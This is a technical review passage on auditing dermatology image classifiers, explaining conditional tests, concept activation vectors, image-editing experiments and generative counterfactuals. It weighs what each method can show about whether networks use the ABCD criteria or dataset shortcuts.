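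The table's figures for dermoscopic structures come from the detailed results, while the text of the 2021 study gives one of nine melanoma models and four of six keratosis models. The kernel test flagged the structures in 20 of 23 outputs, but partial correlation flagged them in only four. Reimers and colleagues think a lesion with many structures is harder to classify but no more likely to get any particular diagnosis. Another possibility is that the effects of different structures cancel out, since some suggest a benign lesion.

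An earlier test of symmetry gave the opposite result. Reimers, Runge and Denzler found that symmetry was relevant to a Perez classifier's score for seborrhoeic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). They used different test images, a different program to measure symmetry and a 5% threshold. With two tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. The later result is better supported because it used about 10,000 images and three tests, but the disagreement is a good reason to repeat any such test on a second set of images.

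### Patches, age and skin colour

Reimers and colleagues call their findings on age, skin colour and coloured patches worrying. The patches are stickers beside many of the moles in the ISIC archive's large study of children, and every image with a patch shows a benign lesion. A network can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is not melanoma.

The vote flagged the patches in 22 of 23 outputs, but this doesn't prove that the patches themselves affected the scores. The images with patches also show children's skin and were taken for one study. Comparing them with other benign images holds the diagnosis fixed but not the patient's age or the camera. In their talk, Reimers and colleagues gave a lower figure for the ensemble, with patches flagged in five of its eight outputs.

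The vote flagged the patient's age in 20 outputs, although the classifiers were never given it. They must have used something visible that varies with age. Reimers and colleagues suggest body hair as an example, but it could be sun damage or some feature of the lesion itself. If melanomas look different in older and younger patients, a classifier that uses only the lesion could still produce scores that vary with age.

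Reimers and colleagues measured skin colour from a 10-by-10-pixel square in the top left corner of each image, excluding images where that corner was black. Lighting and camera settings also affect those pixels. In their talk, they reported a skin-colour bias in the ISIC 2017 competition data, on which the Perez models were trained. That bias may explain why the vote flagged skin colour in all six keratosis models.

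### When size looks like asymmetry

A criterion can pass these tests because it correlates with another feature that the classifier uses. Suppose that, among melanomas, asymmetry correlates with size at 0.5, and size correlates with the score at 0.6. If the classifier responds to size and not to asymmetry, asymmetry will still correlate with the score at about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Holding the diagnosis fixed doesn't remove this correlation, since all these lesions are already melanomas.

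The auditor can hold size fixed as well:

adjusted correlation = (r_AS − r_AZ × r_SZ) / √((1 − r_AZ²) × (1 − r_SZ²))

Here A is asymmetry, S is the score, Z is size, and r is the correlation between the two quantities listed after it. In this example the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so the apparent dependence on asymmetry disappears. In practice some of this dependence often remains because size is measured imperfectly. If the size measurement had a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted correlation would be 0.08, which would be significant at the 1% level with 2,000 melanomas.

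Size is only one candidate, because advanced melanomas may be larger, more asymmetric and more varied in colour than early ones, and all have the same label.

The theory behind the method partly avoids this problem by defining an image as the feature under test plus every feature independent of it. Size is not independent of asymmetry, so when asymmetry is tested, any information the two share counts as part of asymmetry. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap and that the researcher has to decide which information to include in each one. Penzel and colleagues write more explicitly that the method can detect whether information contained in a feature reaches the prediction, but not whether changing the feature would change the prediction.

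In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) connect this limit to a result in the theory of causation that observed patterns generally cannot be used to tell what would happen if someone changed one thing. Answering that question requires data from actual changes. They also object that the conditional tests give only a yes-or-no answer.

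An auditor should report the size and sign of each partial correlation, as well as whether it is significant. With 10,000 lesions, a partial correlation of just 0.026 is significant at the 1% level, although it explains less than 0.1% of the variation that remains in the scores after adjustment. Reimers and colleagues used the squared correlation, which has no sign, so their nine positive test results for asymmetry don't establish that more asymmetric lesions got higher melanoma scores.

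### How concept activation vectors work

Each layer of a network turns an image into a long list of numbers. To find a concept activation vector for asymmetry, the auditor collects these lists for images that doctors labelled asymmetric and images they labelled symmetric. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the asymmetric images.

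If the linear classifier can sort new images correctly, the network encodes something correlated with asymmetry. To test whether the diagnosis depends on it, the auditor calculates the directional derivative, which is how fast the melanoma score would rise if the internal activity moved slightly along the vector. The usual summary, the TCAV score, is the share of melanoma images for which this derivative is positive. A TCAV score above 0.5 means that a slight move along the vector raises the melanoma score for most of these images. The TCAV score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

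Even a meaningless vector gives some TCAV score, so the auditor needs to compare the result with the scores of many vectors trained on random labels. If the melanoma score rises in nearly the same direction for every image, almost any vector will have a TCAV score near 0 or 1, and only the average over many random vectors will be close to 0.5.

### Testing dermatologists' concepts

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* applied this method in 2020 to a network from the University of Campinas in Brazil that distinguishes moles, melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses. The network was one component of the 2017 ISIC competition entry with the best AUC for melanoma. The researchers took concept labels from 823 images in Derm7pt and all 200 images in PH2. They trained each concept vector 20 times on different random selections of images, then used a t-test at the 5% level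 to compare its TCAV scores with those of 50 random vectors.

The table shows how moving towards each concept affected the scores for moles and melanomas.

| Concept | Labels from | Mole score | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | Derm7pt and PH2 | Rises | Falls |
| Regular dots and globules | Derm7pt and PH2 | Rises | Falls |
| Regular streaks | Derm7pt | Rises | Falls |
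| Symmetry | PH2 | Rises | Falls |
| Atypical pigment network | Derm7pt | Falls | Rises |
| Irregular dots and globules | Derm7pt | Falls | Rises |
| Irregular streaks | Derm7pt | Falls | Rises |
| Signs of regression | Derm7pt | Falls | Rises |
| Blue-white veil | Derm7pt | Falls | Rises |
| Asymmetry on both axes | PH2 | Falls | Rises |
| Three or more colours | PH2 | Falls | Rises |

Every direction agrees with the medical literature. All the linear classifiers for the Derm7pt concepts were significantly more accurate than those trained on random labels. The text mentions one TCAV score, for pigment networks in general, that was not significant. The PH2 results are weaker, because many of the linear classifiers did little better than the random ones. The researchers left out any PH2 concept with an accuracy below 55%, but that cutoff is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.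 They did not test border irregularity or diameter.

Asymmetry and three or more colours also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis. The network may therefore use them as evidence against a mole and use other features to distinguish melanoma from keratosis.

Defresne, Coutier and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, obtained even clearer scores for a commercial classifier that their own companies develop. They used the 1,011-case atlas that Derm7pt is based on. All seven signs in the 7-point checklist had TCAV scores close to 1 for melanoma, and all seven counted against a mole. But a second model, trained to recognise the signs from the classifier's internal activity, was right only about 75% of the time. They suggest that the atlas may be too small. It's also possible that the seven vectors shared something besides the signs.

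### When a vector contains more than its concept

A network can encode a criterion without using it to make predictions. Suppose a network has only two internal numbers, the first rising with the variety of colours and the second with asymmetry, and its melanoma score is twice the first number. A vector that captures only asymmetry is (0, 1). The score changes by 2 for each unit of the first number and by 0 for each unit of the second, so the derivative along this vector is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, even though the network encodes asymmetry.

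Now suppose that the asymmetric lesions in the labelled images also tend to have more colours. The linear classifier can use both differences to separate the groups, so it might produce the vector (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is now 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every image. This gives asymmetry the maximum TCAV score of 1, entirely because of the colour component of the vector.

The diagnosis itself can confound a vector in the same way. PH2 has 40 melanomas and 160 moles, and 52 of its lesions are asymmetric on both axes. Suppose 35 of those 52 are melanomas, compared with 5 of the other 148. A linear classifier for asymmetry that recognised only melanoma would then correctly classify 67% of the asymmetric lesions and 97% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. Moving along its vector would raise the melanoma score because the vector points towards melanoma.

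The random vectors would not reveal this problem. In the 2020 study, they came from randomly labelled images that included no melanomas or moles, so they had no connection with melanoma. If a concept vector beats them, it contains something relevant to the score, but that might be the concept, a related concept or the diagnosis. The t-test can also exaggerate the evidence, because the 20 vectors for each PH2 concept came from the same 200 images. Training more vectors on those images would make the p-value smaller without adding any lesions.

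A better control would use random labels that are as correlated with the diagnosis as the real ones. In the PH2 example, the auditor would randomly choose 35 melanomas and 17 moles, label them "asymmetric", and train a vector on these false labels. After repeating this many times, the auditor could check whether the real asymmetry vector had larger derivatives than the false ones. Derivatives are better than TCAV scores for this comparison because both kinds of vector could have TCAV scores near 1.

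Training the vector on moles alone would remove the diagnosis more directly, but it needs a larger collection. PH2 may have as few as 12 asymmetric moles, because up to 40 of its 52 asymmetric lesions could be melanomas. Correlated concepts would still be a problem, so the auditor can choose symmetric and asymmetric moles with similar sizes and numbers of colours, or use a method such as ICON decomposition, which handles several concepts at once.

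The two methods gave different results for colour. In the 2021 study, the vote did not flag colour in any of the three melanoma models that used a network design called Inception-v4. The 2020 study found that three or more colours raised the melanoma score of a network with the same design. The networks were trained differently, which may fully explain the difference, but the methods may also have contributed. The vector did not hold the diagnosis fixed, so it may have pointed partly towards melanoma, and the conditional tests used a crude colour count. An auditor could investigate by running both methods on one network, with dermatologists' colour labels and a vector trained only on moles.

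## Removing a criterion from the images

Editing the images is more direct than using conditional tests or concept vectors, which leave the images unchanged. An auditor can make a lesion symmetric, hide its border or remove its colour, and see what happens to the predictions. Researchers do this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a classifier uses only the hue of a lesion and has an AUC of 0.90. When an auditor tests it on greyscale copies of the test images, its AUC falls to about 0.5, which correctly suggests that it depends on hue. The auditor then trains a second network on greyscale images. This network can't use hue, so it learns to use asymmetry and reaches an AUC of 0.88. This result shows that the images contain other information nearly as useful as hue, but it doesn't show what the first classifier uses.

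| Result | Same model, edited images | New model, trained on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUC | The model depended on what the edit removed, or the edit disturbed it in some other way | The remaining information can't replace what the edit removed |
| Small drop in AUC | The model depended little on what the edit removed, or the edit left some of it in | Other information can replace what the edit removed, or the edit left some of it in |

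An edited picture may look unlike anything in the training images, and a model's score may change for that reason alone. Retraining the model on edited pictures helps with this, but it produces a different network from the one the auditor wanted to check.

### Retraining without each letter

In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) retrained networks on images edited to remove asymmetry, border, color or diameter. They left out evolution because few images have any follow-up. They combined the images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC competitions and removed duplicates, leaving 57,964 images: 46,379 for training, 1,159 for validation and 10,426 for testing. They used two network designs, EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet-152, from the winning entry in the 2020 competition. For each design, they trained one network on the original images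 and one on each edited version, then tested each network on images prepared in the same way as its training images.

The edits relied on masks drawn by another network, which sometimes misplaced the lesion.

- To remove asymmetry, they centred the picture on the lesion, rotated it by a random angle, and mirrored the top right quarter across both axes to replace the other three.
- To remove the border, they covered the lesion's edge with a thick black line, which they smoothed so that it would not trace the notches.
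- To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. In a more extreme version, they gave the network only the mask, a plain silhouette of the lesion.
- To remove diameter, they cropped or padded each picture so that the lesion filled 80% of it.

They also tested every network on 25,849 dermoscopic images taken at the University Hospital of Modena between 2003 and 2019. Only 7% of these show a ruler, 1.9% show ink, and none show coloured patches. The table gives the AUC for melanoma on both test sets.

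| Training and test images | EfficientNet-B3, ISIC | ResNet-152, ISIC | EfficientNet-B3, Modena | ResNet-152, Modena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.798 | 0.787 |
| Symmetry imposed | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| Border covered | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.790 | 0.756 |
| Greyscale | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.767 | 0.686 |
| Mask only | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Size equalised | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.810 | 0.766 |

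With an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5, imposing symmetry reduced EfficientNet-B3's sensitivity on the ISIC images from 0.718 to 0.540. When Bolelli and colleagues instead chose a cut-off for each network from its validation images, sensitivity was 0.952 for the original images and 0.963 for the symmetric ones, while specificity fell from 0.802 to 0.726. Much of the first drop therefore came from the retrained network giving lower scores overall, rather than from it ranking the lesions less well. The choice of cut-off mattered even more for the mask-only network, which detected 6.6% of melanomas at 0.5 and 85.4% at about 0.06.

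### What the small drops mean

Bolelli and colleagues conclude that networks learn by themselves to extract the features known to matter for melanoma, and that when one feature is missing the others are enough. Only the second conclusion follows from their results, because they retrained the networks each time they removed a feature. Covering the border lowered EfficientNet-B3's AUC by only 0.006, which means that a network can do almost as well when trained without the border. The network trained on the original images may still have depended heavily on it. They acknowledge that their performance figures alone can't show whether the remaining features are medical signs or shortcuts, and they turn to Grad-CAM for support, but its heat maps can't show this either.

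The drops in AUC are also larger than they look, because the AUC was already close to its maximum. In pairs of a melanoma and another lesion, EfficientNet-B3 misranked 3.3% with the original images and 5.5% with the symmetric ones, about 1.7 times as many. For ResNet-152, the share nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 8.1%. But the study gives no margins of error, so a change in AUC of 0.006 could easily be due to chance.

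Each edit also removes either more or less than its criterion. The problem is most serious in the symmetric pictures, because each contains only what was in one quarter of the original. A small patch of blue-grey has a three in four chance of disappearing, and otherwise appears four times. The same is true of a ruler at the side of the picture. The drop of 0.022 therefore combines the loss of asymmetry with the loss of most of the lesion, and removing asymmetry alone would probably have caused a smaller drop.

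The black line hides notches and abrupt edges, but it still follows the lesion's general outline, so an elongated or lopsided lesion still looks that way. The line is also thicker when the lesion fills more of the picture, which gives the network another clue to size. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a related problem with edits that subtract an explanation's values from an image. A network retrained on the edited images tends to predict the label from traces of the subtraction rather than from what remains of the picture.

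Greyscale images keep differences in brightness, so black, dark brown and light brown areas still look different. The mask-only images lose all colour, but they also lose every dermoscopic structure and all the surrounding skin, so their low AUC can't be attributed to the loss of colour alone.

Equalising size slightly improved EfficientNet-B3's AUC. One possible reason is that most of the edits were crops, which enlarge the lesion and show it in more detail. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag saw a similar small rise, from 0.948 to 0.955, when they cropped 2018 ISIC images of moles and melanomas to the lesion and retrained (*The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*). If extra detail makes up for lost information about size, the AUC can't show how much the size information helped. The edits may also have left some information about size, because enlarging a small lesion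 also enlarges the hairs across it, and a network could learn to use their thickness as a scale.

A classifier could raise its AUC in several of these experiments by detecting which competition an image in the combined collection came from. Melanomas make up 17.8% of the 2019 competition images but only 1.8% of the 2020 images, so a model that used only the source competition would have an AUC of about 0.75. Differences between cameras and clinics could leave traces of the source in every version that keeps the photograph, including the edited ones.

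The Modena images come from one hospital, so this shortcut can't help there. The AUC on the original Modena images was about 0.17 lower than on the original ISIC images, a bigger fall than any edit caused in the first two columns. Bolelli and colleagues point out that differences in lighting, resolution and cameras can cause such a fall. The Modena results also show that the value of a criterion depends on the network. Converting the images to greyscale lowered ResNet-152's AUC by 0.101, but EfficientNet-B3's by only 0.031.

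### Classifying lesions that the network cannot see

Bolelli and colleagues designed their study partly as a reply to *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), in which Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues hid the lesion itself. Bissoto's team retrained an Inception-v4 network on four versions of a set of 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses.

The original images gave an AUC of 0.863. Blacking out the inside of the lesion but leaving its silhouette lowered the AUC to 0.773. Covering the silhouette with a black rectangle to hide the shape of the border gave an AUC of 0.771. The rectangle was then enlarged to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture, about 70% of the area. This was meant to hide the lesion's size as well, and the AUC fell to 0.711. As a check, a network was also trained on completely black pictures, and its AUC was 0.50.

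Bissoto and colleagues argue that the last version of the images left nothing a doctor could assess with the clinical rules. They therefore attribute the result to dataset bias, meaning patterns from how people collected and photographed the lesions. The network trained on ISIC images had an AUC of 0.715 with the largest rectangle when tested on 872 images from the teaching atlas behind Derm7pt. They suggest the two collections may share the same bias.

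They also found it disturbing that the network did better than 157 German dermatologists, who had an AUC of 0.67 in a separate study. The comparison is loose, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, all of moles or melanomas. A network can beat their AUC simply because its test images are easier.

### Lesion size or dataset bias?

Bolelli and colleagues object that the rectangles still revealed the lesion's size. To show how much this matters, they scored each lesion for melanoma by the share of the picture it covered, with no neural network, and got an AUC of 0.722 on their ISIC test images and 0.698 on the Modena images. They conclude that the evidence for strong bias in the ISIC images does not hold up.

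This objection is a good one for the networks trained on the smaller rectangles, which fitted closely round the lesion, but less so for those trained on the largest. Most of the largest rectangles were the same size, and only lesions too big for that size had a larger one. When Bolelli and colleagues imitated this by treating every rectangle as covering at least 70% of the picture, the AUC from size alone fell to 0.622 on the ISIC images and 0.652 in Modena. A figure of 0.622 leaves much of Bissoto's 0.711 unexplained, though the two studies used different images.

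Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) separated size from background more directly in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, a follow-up that Bolelli and colleagues do not discuss. They replaced the background of every picture with the same average image and retrained the networks.

| Version | AUC with the real background | AUC with one average background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
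| Lesion blacked out, silhouette visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle round the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the last row, the second network could use little except the size and position of the rectangle. Its AUC of 0.598 is close to the 0.622 that Bolelli and colleagues got from size alone. The real background raised the AUC by another 0.113, which is slightly more than half of the original network's advantage over guessing. The rectangles therefore did leak information about the lesion, as Bolelli and colleagues say, but Bissoto and colleagues are also right that the background contains a good deal of information.

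It isn't clear how much of the background information is a shortcut. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding skin may contain real clues, such as sun damage. They labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers, hair, ink and dark corners, and none correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The strongest correlation was −0.13, for coloured patches. They suggest that a network may combine many weak clues, or use differences in equipment that people can't see.

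The result is also weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, because a network given only the background must learn to use it, while one given the whole picture may hardly need it. In a 2020 talk on the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues drew the milder conclusion that ordinary models are "less biased than previously thought (but they are still biased)". In their masking study, Nunnari and colleagues did the reverse experiment. They covered the outer 30% of each picture and retrained the network, and the AUC fell only from 0.948 to 0.937. This small drop can't show that the original network ignored the edges of the picture, for the same reason that Bolelli's small drops can't show that a network ignored the border of the lesion.

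Size is a doubtful clue, because a lesion's share of the picture is not its diameter in millimetres. A round lesion 6 mm across covers 20% of a square picture that shows 12 mm of skin from side to side, and 44% of one that shows 8 mm. If doctors take closer pictures of lesions that worry them, the share of the picture will predict melanoma even among lesions of the same real size, making it a shortcut like the ruler. Bissoto and colleagues note that no photographic guidelines keep sizes comparable between cases. Bolelli and colleagues also suggest that size may be linked with malignancy partly because large, irregular melanomas are hard to fit into the picture.

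Bolelli's mask-only networks had AUCs of 0.802 and 0.850 on the ISIC images, well above the 0.722 from area alone, which suggested that they had learned something about shape. On the Modena images, their AUCs were 0.703 and 0.688, against 0.698 from area, so whatever they had learned beyond size was of almost no use at another hospital.

### Editing images for a fixed model

To find out what a particular classifier uses, the auditor has to leave the classifier unchanged and edit only the images. Stieler, Rabe and Bauer (2021), in *Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI*, built such edits into LIME, replacing its grey patches with changes based on the ABCD rule of dermoscopy. They tested MobileNet, a small network they had trained on the moles and melanomas in HAM10000. It recognised 144 of 216 test melanomas.

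They edited the images for two of the four criteria, border and colour, and left asymmetry and structures for later work. Each edit had two directions, one meant to make the lesion look more like a melanoma and the other less.

- For a more suspicious border, they blurred the edge so that the lesion faded into the skin. For a less suspicious one, they drew a sharp line round it in the average colour of the nearby area.
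- For more suspicious colour, they added semi-transparent patches in various shades of brown. For less suspicious colour, they tinted the whole lesion a single colour but left its structures visible.

As controls, they rotated the picture and shifted it sideways, neither of which should affect the diagnosis. They made 50 versions in each direction, from slight to strong, and plotted the network's score for each.

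They show the results for four images. For a melanoma the network classified correctly, both the border and the colour edits moved the score as they expected. For a correctly classified mole, the colour edits also had the expected effect, but blurring and sharpening the border each lowered the mole score. For a melanoma the network missed, both border edits lowered the melanoma score. If the network used border sharpness consistently, blurring and sharpening should move the score in opposite directions. When both move it the same way, the network may be responding to the editing itself.

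The controls are another reason for caution. For the correctly classified melanoma, shifting the picture reduced the average score from 0.972 to 0.907. For a single score, that drop would lower the odds of melanoma from about 35 to 1 to about 10 to 1. For the two misclassified lesions, rotation and shifting raised and lowered the scores without a clear pattern. Stieler and colleagues sensibly take this as a sign that the network is not robust on those images. It also means a similar change after a border edit can't be attributed to the border.

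Their border edits have a more basic problem because they treat a sharp line as a move away from melanoma, although the cited dermoscopy rule gives points towards melanoma for an abrupt edge. A classifier that followed the rule would appear to respond in the wrong direction. The colour edits have a narrower fault because they add only shades of brown. In Carrera's data, white, blue, black and red were the colours that raised the odds of melanoma, so a classifier could ignore the brown patches and still use colour well.

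The four images also can't show how the classifier behaves in general, because Stieler and colleagues chose only lesions for which at least one of the edits changed the diagnosis. They present the method as a way to explain single predictions. An audit would need to combine results from many images, which they suggest as a next step.

### How an edit can mislead

Training a network on real photographs does not make its output reliable on images that no camera could take. A black line round a lesion creates an edge much stronger than any in normal skin, and a mirrored lesion has a seam down the middle. Filters that respond to edges will react to both, so the melanoma score may change a lot even if the network does not use border irregularity or asymmetry. Bissoto and colleagues raise this problem for methods that cover part of the image, warning that a patch of solid colour can disrupt the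 network's output, while a blur may have little or no effect.

Some edits change criteria other than the intended one. For example, blurring the edge mixes the lesion's colours with the skin's, which can add a new shade. An auditor can check for this by measuring every criterion before and after the edit, using the formulas described earlier. An edit meant to change asymmetry should leave the number of colours and the border values almost the same.

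Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did a similar check on edits to 800 everyday photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They compared several ways of smoothing away texture, the fine detail of a surface, and measured how much texture and shape remained on a scale where the original image scores 1.

| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares edges | 0.52 | 0.80 |
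| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur, which averages all nearby pixels equally | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Box blur removes the most texture, but it also destroys most of the shape, so if a model did badly on those images, it would be unclear which loss was responsible. Burgert and colleagues therefore prefer the bilateral filter, and they use two different edits for each feature. Agreement between the two edits is helpful because they are unlikely to leave the same traces. They also report that medical-imaging models rely mainly on colour. However, their two colour edits, greyscale conversion and mixing up the colour channels, don't test whether a model uses the variety of colours in a lesion.

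### Control edits

Rotating and shifting an image tests whether a classifier's scores are stable, but doesn't leave the artifacts that editing a lesion's border or symmetry does. A better control applies the same editing operation without changing the criterion.

| Edit to the criterion | Control edit | What the control can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror one half of the lesion onto the other | Cut the lesion along the same line and rejoin the original halves with the same blending | A response to the seam |
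| Blur or sharpen the lesion's edge | Blur or sharpen an equally long strip of healthy skin | A response to the blur or the line |
| Add patches of new colours | Add patches of the same size and opacity in a colour the lesion already has | A response to the outlines of the patches |
| Enlarge the lesion within the picture | Enlarge it and then shrink it back to its original size | A response to the loss of fine detail |

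The auditor can then subtract the effect of the control. Suppose a melanoma scores 0.90 before editing, 0.70 after the auditor makes it symmetric and 0.80 after the control cut. In log-odds, these scores are 2.20, 0.85 and 1.39. The symmetry edit lowered the score by 1.35 and the control by 0.81, which leaves 0.54 that might be due to symmetry. Without the control, the auditor would have overestimated the effect by a factor of 2.5. The subtraction is approximate, because the two effects may not add up.

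Mirroring also discards half the lesion, and the control cut does not. The auditor can reduce this problem by making two versions, one from each half, and averaging the change in the score. A blue-grey patch on the left will appear twice in one version and not at all in the other, so it appears twice across the pair, as it would in two copies of the original. Bolelli's method could use all four quarters in the same way. The effects of losing the patch and doubling it won't cancel exactly if the classifier responds much more to the loss.

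It also helps to test the edit on lesions that already meet the target. Mirroring an almost perfectly symmetric mole should hardly change the image or its score. If the score moves by as much as it does for lopsided moles, the edit is at fault. The auditor should report results for moles and melanomas separately, since an edit that makes every lesion look strange might push all the scores towards the same diagnosis.

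Some edits need fewer precautions because they imitate things that happen in real photographs. A carefully added ruler looks much like a real one, and a slight colour shift resembles a change of lighting or camera. A slight colour shift can also help to confirm a pattern found in generated images. Asymmetry is much harder to change convincingly by hand, because a natural lesion has no seam and its colours, structures and outline vary together.

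## Having dermatologists read generated counterfactual images

A generative network can learn from real photographs to change features that are hard to edit by hand, such as asymmetry and pigment networks. A counterfactual image is an altered photograph that looks realistic but gets a different prediction from the classifier. An auditor can generate hundreds of these images and ask dermatologists what changed.

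DeGrave, Cai and colleagues built an audit on this idea. They described it in a 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. For each photograph, they generated one version that the classifier labeled benign and another it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists then recorded the differences without knowing which was which.

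### Training a generator against a classifier

The generator receives a photograph and a target range for the classifier's score, such as 0 to 0.1 or 0.9 to 1. The classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to meet three requirements.

- The new image must look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from photographs, and the generator learns to make this harder.
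- The classifier's score for the new image must be close to the target.
- The change must be reversible. If the generator takes the new image and the original score range as its input, it must produce something close to the original photograph. This keeps the picture recognisable as the same lesion.

The researchers choose the weight of each requirement. An earlier version of the method gave reversibility a weight of 100, but DeGrave and colleagues reduced it to 3 because they wanted changes that people could see. The size of the changes therefore depends on this choice as well as on the classifier.

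They also fixed a flaw in the earlier method, whose discriminator compared each generated image only with real images that had similar classifier scores. If melanomas in the training images often had hair across them, the generator could add hair to its malignant versions even if the classifier ignored hair. The new discriminator compares generated images with all the real images.

To test the correction, they trained a classifier on ordinary lesion images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The classifier had never seen the dot, so its predictions were unlikely to depend on it. The old method changed the dot, while the corrected method left it alone. This is a useful negative control, but a dot in the corner is easy to separate from a lesion, so the test doesn't show that the generator can change a lesion's colour without also changing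 its border.

### Five classifiers and three sets of images

The audit covered five classifiers. It required access to the networks themselves, and the developers of some other well-known systems declined to share theirs. The researchers extracted the two phone apps' networks from the Android installation files.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known 2017 academic system | Clinical and dermoscopic |
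| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic system, with a later version approved for use in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Not published |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Not published |
| SIIM-ISIC | Three networks imitating the 90-network winner of the 2020 ISIC competition | Dermoscopic |

DeGrave and colleagues used only images of melanomas and of harmless lesions that can look like them, such as moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. The dermoscopic set had 20,260 images from the 2019 ISIC competition, mostly of light skin. The clinical set had 889 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection from online dermatology atlases. Fitzpatrick17k is named after the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest skin) to type VI (the darkest). It covers a wider range of skin tones than ISIC, but its diagnoses are less reliable because many may lack laboratory confirmation.

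A third collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), supplied 282 clinical images from Stanford's clinics. It includes many patients with skin types V and VI, and a laboratory confirmed every diagnosis. Stanford released the images only after the researchers had obtained the five classifiers, so none could have been trained on them. All five performed poorly on DDI. Its variety of skin tones may be one reason, but it also includes rare conditions and probably more difficult lesions than usual. DDI was too small to train a generator, so DeGrave and colleagues used it only to measure accuracy.

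They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of the other two image sets. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. When they retrained a generator for Scanoma, the main differences between the benign and malignant versions of its images stayed the same.

### From pairs of images to counts

A pair passed the first screening only if the classifier put the two images on opposite sides of the cut-off. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible faults, such as marks resembling water droplets. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers kept a photograph only if its pairs for all five classifiers passed. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

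Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined the pairs independently. The software shuffled the classifiers and randomly placed the malignant version on the left or right. For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the version that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

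Comparing two generated versions is safer than comparing one with the original photograph. If the generator slightly smooths every image, the smoothing will appear in both versions, and the dermatologists won't mistake it for something the classifier uses.

For each classifier, the researchers calculated how often the dermatologists noted each difference. They counted a feature as malignant or benign only if the dermatologists saw more of it in that version over twice as often as in the other. For example, if the malignant version had more hair in 40% of pairs and the benign version had more in 15%, hair would count as a malignant feature. If the figures were 40% and 25%, it would count as neither.

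### What differed between the versions

The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier on both image sets. The table lists the main findings.

| Feature | Version that usually showed more of it |
|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant, with all five classifiers |
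| Atypical pigment network | Malignant, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection on dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, but sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
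| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, in clinical images |

The number of colours belongs to C in both clinical rules, so this is some evidence that the classifiers use this criterion in the right direction. Darkness alone is a weaker match, because C is mainly about variety of colour and a mole can be uniformly dark. Uneven borders were a notable difference only for ModelDerm on clinical images. Asymmetry was not among the ten most notable differences in either image set.

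Darker pigment made ModelDerm less likely to predict melanoma in dermoscopic images, possibly because it was trained only on clinical images. A dermatologist would not normally treat darker pigment as a reason to rule out melanoma. For one melanoma that ModelDerm missed, the generated malignant version had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair than the benign version.

Features outside the lesion are harder to judge. Brown spots can indicate sun damage, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. But pinkness probably comes from the lighting or the camera, and DeGrave calls such associations spurious in *More than skin deep*, an article from the University of Washington's Allen School. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, suggests that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because many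 melanomas in its training images were on hairy skin. That could explain some of the clinical results, but hair usually had the opposite effect in dermoscopic images.

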